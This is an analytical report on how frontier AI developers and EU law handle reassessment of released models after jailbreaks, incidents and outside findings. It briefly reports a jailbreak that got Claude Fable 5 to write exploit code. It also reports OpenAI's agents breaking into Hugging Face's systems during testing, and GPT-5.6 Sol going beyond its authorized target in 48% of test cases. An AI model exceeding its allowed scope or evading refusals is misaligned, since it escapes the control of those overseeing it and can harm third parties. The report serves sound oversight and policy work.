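# Reassessing a released AI model after misuse reports, incidents and outside findings

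## Why a released model may need a second assessment

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, test each model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. More evidence arrives after release. Customers use the model in ways the testers never tried, criminals probe it, researchers publish ways around its refusals, and government institutes run their own tests. A reassessment is a formal second look at a released model. It may cover what the model can do, the safeguards that keep those abilities from causing harm, or both. Promises to review safeguards are more common than promises to make a new finding about capabilities, so anyone checking whether a reassessment took place has to ask which of the two the developer reassessed.

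### How a developer clears a model for release

Developers usually test a model's capabilities, compare the results with a threshold, choose safeguards and decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, describes this process in fair detail. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and defines in advance the levels of dangerous capability at which a model must have stronger safeguards. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of route. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in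 many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention.

Automated tests first measure proxies for the dangerous ability, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that indicate the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders. The group either makes a capability finding, which states whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper work such as expert testing or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed it, a second report covers safeguards, which include refusals, usage monitoring and restricted access. This report describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well each safeguard works, and the residual risk with those safeguards in place. The group then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides.

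Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows a similar order. Google identifies risks, assesses capabilities, applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk and decides whether to accept it. If a model reaches one of the main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, Google also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular deployment is acceptably safe. Google considers a model below all of its thresholds acceptable without further argument, because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm.

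The capability finding therefore matters a great deal, because if testers wrongly place a model below a threshold, nobody has to show that its safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company found that GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, then strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions and released the model on 3 September 2026.

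### Why one round of testing gives a lower bound

The risk from a released model can change even if its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same. One reason is elicitation, which means trying to get the most out of a model through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse.

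The reasoning is simple enough to put in symbols. Let *s(e)* be the model's performance under elicitation method *e*, let *T* be the methods that the testers tried, and let *U* be the methods that users will try over the model's life. If *U* includes everything in *T*, then

max *s(e)* over *U* ≥ max *s(e)* over *T*.

Trying more methods can raise the best result and cannot lower it. But the condition on *U* does not always hold. OpenAI aims to test at the highest settings, with the best scaffolds available at the time (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Most users don't have such a version, so on release day the testers may be able to get more out of the model than the public can. This advantage shrinks as scaffolds improve and people find ways past the refusals. Google warns that other actors may put significantly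 more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do, except in applying its models to AI research, where it does not expect anyone to outdo it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, repeats the view that test results are a lower bound on a model's capability, but adds that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. These claims are in some tension, because a low score can help rule this out only if the testers allow for what better elicitation would have added. OpenAI provides for safety margins, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. But it is hard to know how large the margin should be.

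The two scores of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, which a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran Astra on two harnesses, a harness being the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of letting them overflow. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the first and 99.9% on the second. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at every level of reasoning effort:

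| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the second harness with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A tester who had used only the Standard harness, even at maximum effort, might reasonably have thought that 62.7% was close to the model's limit.

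The 37-point gap was measured on puzzle games and does not carry over to a test of hacking or biology. It was also not a late discovery, since ARC Prize reported both figures together. An episode from July 2026 is closer to a late discovery about a model already in use. OpenAI examined the official harness because it was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, and that it dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching on two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. Both settings were available in OpenAI's public programming interface, and ChatGPT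 already used them.

A score needs to be reported with the harness used to produce it. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with an earlier 7.8% for Sol, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning this difference.

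### What else changes after release

Developers also add tools. ARC Prize tested Astra on a third harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built small programs for each game. For one maze game it wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A release decision should also consider the two together, because a finding about a model that can only chat does not show what it can do with a code interpreter and a network connection.

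New products can change how a model is used within weeks of its release. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works around the clock has more time to pursue a task, and more chances to go wrong, than a model that answers one question at a time. Wider access can also raise the risk, even without new tools. Google notes that a small private deployment may pose substantially less risk than a public one, and a failure too rare to appear among a few hundred testers may turn up among millions of users.

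Safeguards can also fail after release. A jailbreak (a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) may spread among users in days. Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief could remove the safeguards entirely. Either would let attackers use more of the model's capabilities, even though the capabilities themselves had not changed.

Changes outside the model can also raise or lower its estimated risk. Google's assessors may consider how often people have tried to misuse comparable models and what other public models offer. A run of attempted attacks would call for stronger safeguards, while a rival model with the same abilities and weaker protection would reduce the extra risk that the first model adds. The second argument is convenient for a developer. Before relaxing its safeguards on these grounds, OpenAI requires itself to confirm the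 rival's release rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

### Signals, triggers and what they put in doubt

A signal is any evidence from outside the developer's planned tests that bears on the risk of a released model. Many signals reach the developer through its own operations. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, warnings from employees, support tickets, and notices from regulators or the press among the ways it detects incidents. Providers also publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe how malicious actors used their services. Researchers contribute papers, jailbreaks and better harnesses, sometimes through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, and government institutes contribute test results. Other signals are events, such as serious incidents and near misses. A serious incident involves a model and causes one of the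 grave harms listed in EU law, and the provider must report it to the authorities. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not.

Most signals only need to be recorded. A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that requires the developer to reopen an assessment when a signal meets it. A company might decide to reopen the assessment within a week if an independently confirmed jailbreak yields working attack code. Without such a rule, the response depends on who reads the report and what else the company has planned that month.

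What the signal puts in doubt also matters, and it may be the capability finding. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out, based on internal tests, that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and run further evaluations, and it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. This revision came before release, so it was not a reassessment in the sense used above, but the finding for a released model can change in the same way. The remedy in both cases is more tests, with stronger elicitation.

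In other cases the finding still holds, but the safeguards are in doubt. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to a personal blog by baquir, the cause of the controls was a jailbreak that Amazon researchers found and used to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the capability was "widely available from other models" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On that view, the report revealed a weakness in the safeguards but nothing new about the model's abilities. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reported that the models came back after 19 days with new safeguards and changes to access. Anthropic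 may well be right about the capability, but it was judging its own model. A jailbreak shows what a model does once its refusals fail, so a developer that only fixes the safeguards may miss evidence about the model's capabilities in the output.

The doubt can also extend to the threat model, which describes who or what could cause severe harm with a model and how, or to the framework built on it. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No malicious customer was involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident and the early evidence about Astra as adding urgency to the company's work on monitoring and containment throughout training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,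 reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and had committed to halting further development of such a model until it did.

A developer that revises its threat model may run new tests on models it cleared under the old one. After the break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran Sol without its production safeguards, so the 48% measures the model's own tendency, not how often customers would have seen the behaviour.

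## How the developers' own frameworks treat outside evidence

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release and what protections the release needs. The frameworks from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic describe the testing of new models at length, but their rules for evidence that arrives after release are scattered across several clauses. How binding a rule is depends largely on whether the developer wrote that it "will" do something or that it "may".

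### Which versions apply

Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, the fourth version in under two years. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, created the Safety Advisory Group and limited deployment or development based on a model's level of risk, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Version 2 followed in April 2025. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but does not appear to have published it by late November. The 2025 version therefore still matters, although part of it is out of date. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a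 Critical level. But when it announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, it still linked to the 2025 announcement.

OpenAI also has the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its handling of the most serious risks. The newer framework has a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

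A third document may follow. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. Those practices concern models in training, so the framework alone would not settle what happens to a model customers already use.

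### What reopens a capability finding

An outside team could build better software around a released model and get it to do something the developer's testers never saw, even though the weights haven't changed since release. Does any clause in the developer's framework then require the developer to test the model again?

Google's framework does not seem to require a new full test in response to outside evidence. Google runs its full test against the thresholds, called a critical capability assessment, before a new model's first external release, except for some low-risk releases such as trials with a few trusted testers. It requires another full test for a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check this, staff compare the versions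 at the end of a post-training run, which refines a model after its main training. They look at the model's origin, size, modality (text, images and so on) and general benchmark scores, and they may add a light version of the dangerous-capability tests.

This procedure starts when Google changes the model, so an outside discovery about an unchanged model does not trigger it. Google does write that it manages risk before and after deployment, and that it reviews external evaluations and post-market monitoring (information gathered after release about a model's abilities, use and effects) "as appropriate". Google's staff can therefore use the outside team's result, but this clause does not require them to repeat the full test because of it.

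Alert thresholds offer a more promising route for outside evidence. Google sets these slightly below each Critical Capability Level, as an early warning, and may base them on test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information". When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google "will" assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. An outside result could start this process if Google had decided beforehand to count such results. But if Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead of strengthening protections.

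The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, relied more on fixed intervals. Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3.1 has no such interval for capability tests. Fixed intervals are crude, because a model can change a lot in two months or hardly at all in six, but outsiders can use dates to check whether a developer kept to them. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether a developer followed a standard of material change.

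OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar gap because it is triggered by a new or updated deployment. The deployment must have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report, the company's written case for its protections. A released model can come back into scope if OpenAI substantially changes the conditions of its use, for instance by allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing the weights or adding significant features. An update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable also counts. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

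The ARC-AGI-3 episode with GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the gap. Two settings already available to customers roughly tripled the model's score. A comparable discovery about the model's hacking ability would not match any of OpenAI's listed examples, because neither the model nor its deployment would have changed. OpenAI does promise to follow advances in elicitation and to "reassess our evaluations as needed", but that promise is about the tests. Improved tests would apply to the next model, but OpenAI does not commit to running them on models it has already released.

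The Frontier Governance Framework narrows the gap for models subject to the EU AI Act. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, it "will" update its Model Report "as appropriate" after completing a risk assessment. The Model Report is the document in which a company that has signed the EU's code of practice explains to the European authorities why a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI itself judges whether the grounds are reasonable. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. This risk assessment includes tests against capability thresholds, so the commitment is probably the closest OpenAI comes to promising a new capability finding for an unchanged model.

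Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last report, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The first of these works badly when better elicitation shows that a model could do more all along, because someone reading the exception literally could say that the model's capabilities had not changed. A sensible reviewer would compare the new evidence with the last report's claims, but the wording does not require this.

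Between these reviews, OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to believe the model's risk profile has materially changed. An outside report could well give it such a reason. The test results would help the company decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new Model Report.

Anthropic once had a much more direct rule. Under its 2023 policy, if a deployed model turned out to have capabilities that the company had failed to draw out, and it passed the tests for a higher level of danger, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and examine existing uses for serious risks. This first response was fixed in advance and applied no matter who made the discovery. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether, because it set its test thresholds with a safety margin.

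By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had moved to a more general scheme. It made preliminary assessments of new and existing models as needed, and required a full one if a model's effective compute had increased fourfold or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements had accumulated. The second condition suits released models because it accounts for better methods even before anyone has shown a dangerous result. Anthropic measured the six months by the calendar because it lacked a better measure of improvement. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Version 3 moved the emphasis to Risk Reports, in which Anthropic periodically assesses the overall risk from its models. Later evidence can be included in the next report, but a discovery made the week after publication may have to wait unless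 something prompts an earlier update.

### What happens when safeguards are in doubt

The promises are firmer when evidence suggests that a safeguard is failing. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it "will validate the information being received" and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. In practice, staff would first reproduce a reported jailbreak and then ask whether the remaining protection keeps the risk low enough. OpenAI sets no deadline for either step and does not commit to a particular outcome. Still, an auditor could ask for the record of the validation, and the lack of one would be informative.

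The clause does not mention capabilities. After a jailbreak like the one found in Claude Fable 5, a developer following OpenAI's wording exactly would confirm the report, repair the safeguard and perhaps test the repair, but would not have to reassess its capability finding. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of version 2, likewise describes an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards.

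Outside evidence also helps OpenAI when it first assesses safeguards. The measures it suggests for a Safeguards Report include the number of jailbreaks found through monitoring and reports in earlier deployments, the results of public jailbreak bounties, and the time taken to patch a new jailbreak. For the risk that a model acts harmfully of its own accord, it suggests looking at reports from users inside and outside the company. These measures are examples rather than requirements, but they mean that jailbreak reports about one model can count against the safeguards of the next if OpenAI reuses those safeguards, as it expects to do often.

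Version 2 also ended a practice that had blurred the difference between capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI had been rerunning its capability tests on models with their safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses the test questions gets a low score, even if a patient attacker could get answers by rephrasing them. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately. It also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

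Google's framework allows it to reopen more of its assessment than OpenAI's does, but commits it to less. Google says that findings from incidents and other post-market monitoring "may" lead it to revise a model's safety case, mitigations or estimated residual risk. It says it "will" submit material updates of a safety case to the appropriate governance function for review, but the framework does not require staff to submit anything if they see a report and decide not to update anything.

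This clause also applies only to models that have reached one of Google's thresholds. If Google wrongly places a model below all of them, the model has no safety case to update, and Google has to consider outside evidence of the mistake under the general provisions on risk assessment. Version 3.1 reduced this problem by adding Tracked Capability Levels, which capture significant rather than severe harm. Google has defined one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and one for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to discover and use details of its own situation. It has defined none for cyberattacks, so a model that Google judges just under the critical level for cyber still has no post-deployment process of this kind for that risk.

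Google makes an unusually firm commitment for models that reach its level for stealth and situational awareness. It "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of misalignment, the risk that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google does not need to receive a report before it conducts these reviews, but it does not state how often they take place.

The table sets Google's current framework beside OpenAI's two documents.

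| What happens | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates a released model | Will run a full capability assessment if the gain is material and could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Will test it if it may reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | May run lighter tests |
| Outsiders get more out of an unchanged model | Reviews external evaluations as appropriate | Reassesses its tests as needed | May run lighter tests; for EU models, will update the Model Report if the basis for accepting the risk is materially undermined |
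| Safeguards appear to fail | May update the risk assessment, safety case and mitigations of a model at a threshold | Will validate the evidence and review the safeguards | Uses monitoring and expert advice to decide whether it needs more measures |
| An incident occurs | May update the same documents | Can ask for urgent review by the Safety Advisory Group | Has procedures for triage and investigation; for EU models, a serious incident may also require a new risk assessment |

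### Who receives the evidence and who decides

A report can reach a company without reaching the people who could change a finding. Under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, judge its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then investigate the root cause, scope and impact, take steps to address the cause, and may write a retrospective. Separately, the company considers whether the law requires it to report the incident.

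The Safety Advisory Group is responsible for capability findings. OpenAI writes that its risk assessments draw on investigations of serious incidents where applicable, so those investigations are meant to inform the group's findings. But neither framework requires the response team to send the group each closed case that bears on a threshold. An engineer could treat a successful attack as a security problem, fix the vulnerability and close the ticket, and the group might never learn that the model had done something it was thought unable to do. It would help if the response team had to state in writing, before closing a case, whether the model's behaviour was consistent with its last capability finding.

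The group's authority is also limited, because it only makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates). Leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision within the group. Leadership can also act without the group, and OpenAI expressly notes that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both and can demand reports and review decisions. The board may reverse a decision where necessary.

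These powers allow a quick response as well as a quick dismissal. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for instance because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed, staff "can request a fast track" for the group to process a report urgently. The chair should also coordinate with leadership on any immediate reaction. This process is well suited to a serious outside discovery, but it depends on somebody recognising that the discovery is serious and requesting the fast track.

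Any employee can also raise a concern about a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI promises to track and appropriately investigate such reports. Employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations, within limits for highly sensitive information. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company began to introduce a new internal process for reporting safety issues. These channels matter for reassessment because an engineer who has watched customers use the model for a month may be the first to doubt an old finding.

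Google's framework gives less detail. It assigns the decisive reviews to "the appropriate governance function" and describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but it does not name the bodies or explain how someone would appeal to them. Google may have clear internal rules, but a researcher who sends it evidence against a finding cannot tell from the framework who will read it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, by comparison, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions on capabilities and safeguards.

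### How another developer's model can loosen the requirements

New evidence does not always argue for more caution. The release of a less protected rival model can argue for less.

The reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk that one deployment adds to existing risk. A model's marginal risk is *R* − *R₀*, where *R* is the expected harm when the model is available and *R₀* is the expected harm when it is not. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, *R₀* rises and the difference shrinks, even though the world has become more dangerous.

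OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards on this ground, subject to the conditions given earlier. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and share information to support its claim that it remains more protective than the rival. It sensibly requires only "reasonable evidence" to start a review of failing safeguards, but rigorous confirmation to relax safeguards.

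But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and any public evidence of how those companies protect them, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary deployment. OpenAI does not repeat the conditions on public acknowledgement there. On a strict reading, they apply whenever a rival's model lowers the requirement, but the rival's model could also be read as one factor among several in a normal decision that needs no announcement. The difference could matter a great deal to outsiders trying to find out why OpenAI's protections became weaker.

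Google sets fewer conditions. It may consider other public models when it assesses residual risk and decides whether to accept it. It may also adjust its recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It does not promise to announce such a change or to remain more careful than companies with weaker security. Google still has to judge the residual risk acceptable, even if a rival is less careful.

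A low count of attempted misuse can also support weaker mitigations at Google. That is reasonable if the monitoring is good, but a company that monitors less closely will also find fewer attempts. A reviewer should ask how much misuse the monitoring would have caught before counting a low number in a model's favour.

Anthropic's version 2.2 contained a similar clause. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would add little to that risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

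There is more than a commercial case for these clauses. If a capability is freely available elsewhere, strict refusals may burden honest users, such as defenders looking for holes in their own software, while attackers switch to the other model. But several developers can reason this way at once. If three companies offer equally capable models with equally weak protection, each can truthfully say that tightening its own model would achieve little, because attackers would still have the other two. If all three tightened, attackers would lose those alternatives. Google writes that some of its mitigations reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the rival prevents it from lowering its protections step by step to match the weakest company, but does not help raise the level of protection across companies.

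### Whether discretionary wording binds anyone

The obvious criticism of these frameworks is that a developer cannot break a commitment that uses only the word "may". Suppose a government institute sends Google convincing evidence that the safeguards on a released model no longer work, and staff read it, decide that the safety case still holds and change nothing. That might be a serious mistake, but it would not breach the clause on post-deployment updates. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "as needed" have much the same effect, even when the commitment uses "will".

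A developer's stated expectations guarantee little. OpenAI said it expected to revise its framework before any model became Critical, but it did not promise to, so it was not in breach when it didn't. Anyone who relied on that statement would still have expected new general rules before the first such model. OpenAI instead described the safeguards required for critical capabilities in its September post about Astra. That may have been adequate for Astra, but a post about one model is a weaker basis than general rules for judging the next.

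The evidence that arrives after release is often poor. A screenshot of a jailbreak may be faked, or may show an answer that sounds dangerous but is wrong. A high score may come from an unusual harness, or from test questions that the model saw in training. If every such report required a full reassessment, anyone could occupy a company's best testers by sending in many of them. Some of the deeper studies that OpenAI lists, such as laboratory work in biology, take considerable resources. A rigid rule may also discourage a company from looking for problems, since finding one would oblige it to act. Google rightly acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing.

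However, this argument supports discretion over what the evidence means much more than discretion over whether to examine credible evidence at all. Without knowing what a credible report will show, a company can commit to recording it, naming someone to check it, finishing the check by a fixed date and writing down the reasons for the decision, while leaving the capability finding open. OpenAI's clause on failing safeguards already has roughly this form, though without the date. Anthropic's 2023 clause shows that a company can also set in advance its first response to a mistaken capability finding and leave later steps to judgement.

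The Frontier Governance Framework has a place where such rules could go. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its justification and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification may no longer hold. If a condition were as specific as "an outside team uses the model to take over a hardened test network without human help," staff would know on release day which report should make them reopen the finding. If it were as vague as "a material change in cyber capability," they would have to argue later about whether a report met it.

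## What European and American law requires after an incident

OpenAI is following the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, when it records the conditions under which its case for a model may fail. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The Act states these duties briefly, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues turn them into a procedure in the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

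The European procedure goes further than most company frameworks, because a company may have to repeat its full risk assessment after a serious incident, including tests of what the model can do. The company must report the incident within days, but has no fixed deadline for finishing the new assessment. California's law also requires incident reports, but does not itself require a new assessment.

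### What a signatory has to monitor

A company that has signed the Code has to monitor a model from its release until the company takes it off the market. The company gathers information about the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (the tools, computing power and access it has) and its effects. The Code lists eleven example methods, and the company must take them into account but doesn't have to use them all. They include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, support for independent research, and searches of known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. If the company runs its own products on the model, it must also monitor the model in those products.

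To find serious incidents, the company must also review sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other businesses how to report an incident. Samwald and colleagues explain that this work has to start before anything goes wrong, because information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company learns what happened. For instance, a company that keeps usage logs for a month would struggle to reconstruct an attack that began in January and came to light in April.

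As part of the monitoring, the company must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) where one is available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The last version is especially useful for checking a capability finding, because refusals are less likely to interfere. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It does not have to give access to a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

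The Code forbids the company from retaliating, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. Closing an evaluator's account because of an embarrassing paper would presumably count as technical retaliation. The evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, break EU law to access users' confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The company may not train its models on the tests without the evaluators' permission.

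Under that disclosure procedure, the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. If an evaluator reports a flaw on Monday 1 March 2027, the company can hold up the paper until Monday 12 April, ignoring public holidays. It can take longer only if exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The exception has no upper limit, and companies will tend to invoke it for the most alarming findings, which are also the most likely to undermine a capability finding. A company that asks for the longer delay has in effect accepted that the finding is serious, so it would struggle to explain why it had not begun a reassessment.

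These protections appear to cover only the evaluators a company has selected, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak using an ordinary customer account can't be very confident of being protected.

### What counts as a ground for reopening the case

Before release, each signatory must list in its Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives a copy of the list. If one of those conditions later occurs, the company has grounds to update the report.

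The Code does not specify how precise the conditions must be, but it does require the company's risk tiers, the levels of capability it uses to judge a risk, to be measurable. A company could write its conditions in similar terms. For example, in the August 2025 version of *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Staff could compare an outside team's result with that threshold on the day it arrived.

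A listed condition is only one of five examples that Samwald and colleagues give of grounds for an update:

- One of the conditions in the Model Report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
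- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because testing methods have improved or the old tests turn out to be a poor guide to real use.

The last ground covers much of what the company frameworks leave out. If a change of settings tripled a released model's score on a hacking test, the company could hardly claim that its earlier tests had measured the model's ability accurately.

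A "similar model" may belong to another company. The Code defines it as one that the signatory can assume, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. A near miss involving a rival's model can therefore oblige a company to reassess its own. This helps counter the argument from marginal risk.

It is less clear whether a serious incident alone requires a company to update its Model Report. The general rule is that a company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". A company could argue that an incident counts only if it has that effect, and that a fatal accident with no bearing on the model's assessed risks would not. But the Code's rule on reviewing a company's framework counts incidents and near misses only if they are likely to indicate that a model's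 risks are unacceptable. The drafters left that qualification out of the rule on Model Reports, which suggests that they meant an incident to count there by itself. Requiring an update after every serious incident seems better to me, as these should be rare, but requiring one after every near miss would be unworkable if a company recorded hundreds of them a month.

### Whether an update requires new capability tests

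Whenever there are grounds to update the Model Report, the company must repeat the full risk assessment. It identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The analysis includes tests of the model, which must use state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, the testers must match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model. An incident can raise this standard. If criminals used a custom scaffold to get more out of a model than the company's testers had, the testers would need something at least as good when they retest it.

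The company does not have to duplicate parts of its earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". If a jailbreak produces only answers that the company already knew the model could give if it did not refuse, the company could reasonably keep its capability results and retest the safeguards. If the model takes over a network that it had failed to take over in testing, the old results are no longer appropriate. Many cases will fall between these two, and the company makes the first judgement itself. A reviewer should ask which old results the company kept and why it thought they still held after the incident.

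Throughout a model's life, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points defined in their frameworks, and use the results, along with monitoring and incident data, to decide whether to investigate further. The November 2025 version of METR's template places these points at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools, among others. The template also requires a full assessment if there is a material change in the decision to accept the risk "or its underlying assumptions". That wording would cover a discovery about an unchanged model. METR cautions that the template may not comply fully with the Code and does not represent METR's recommendations.

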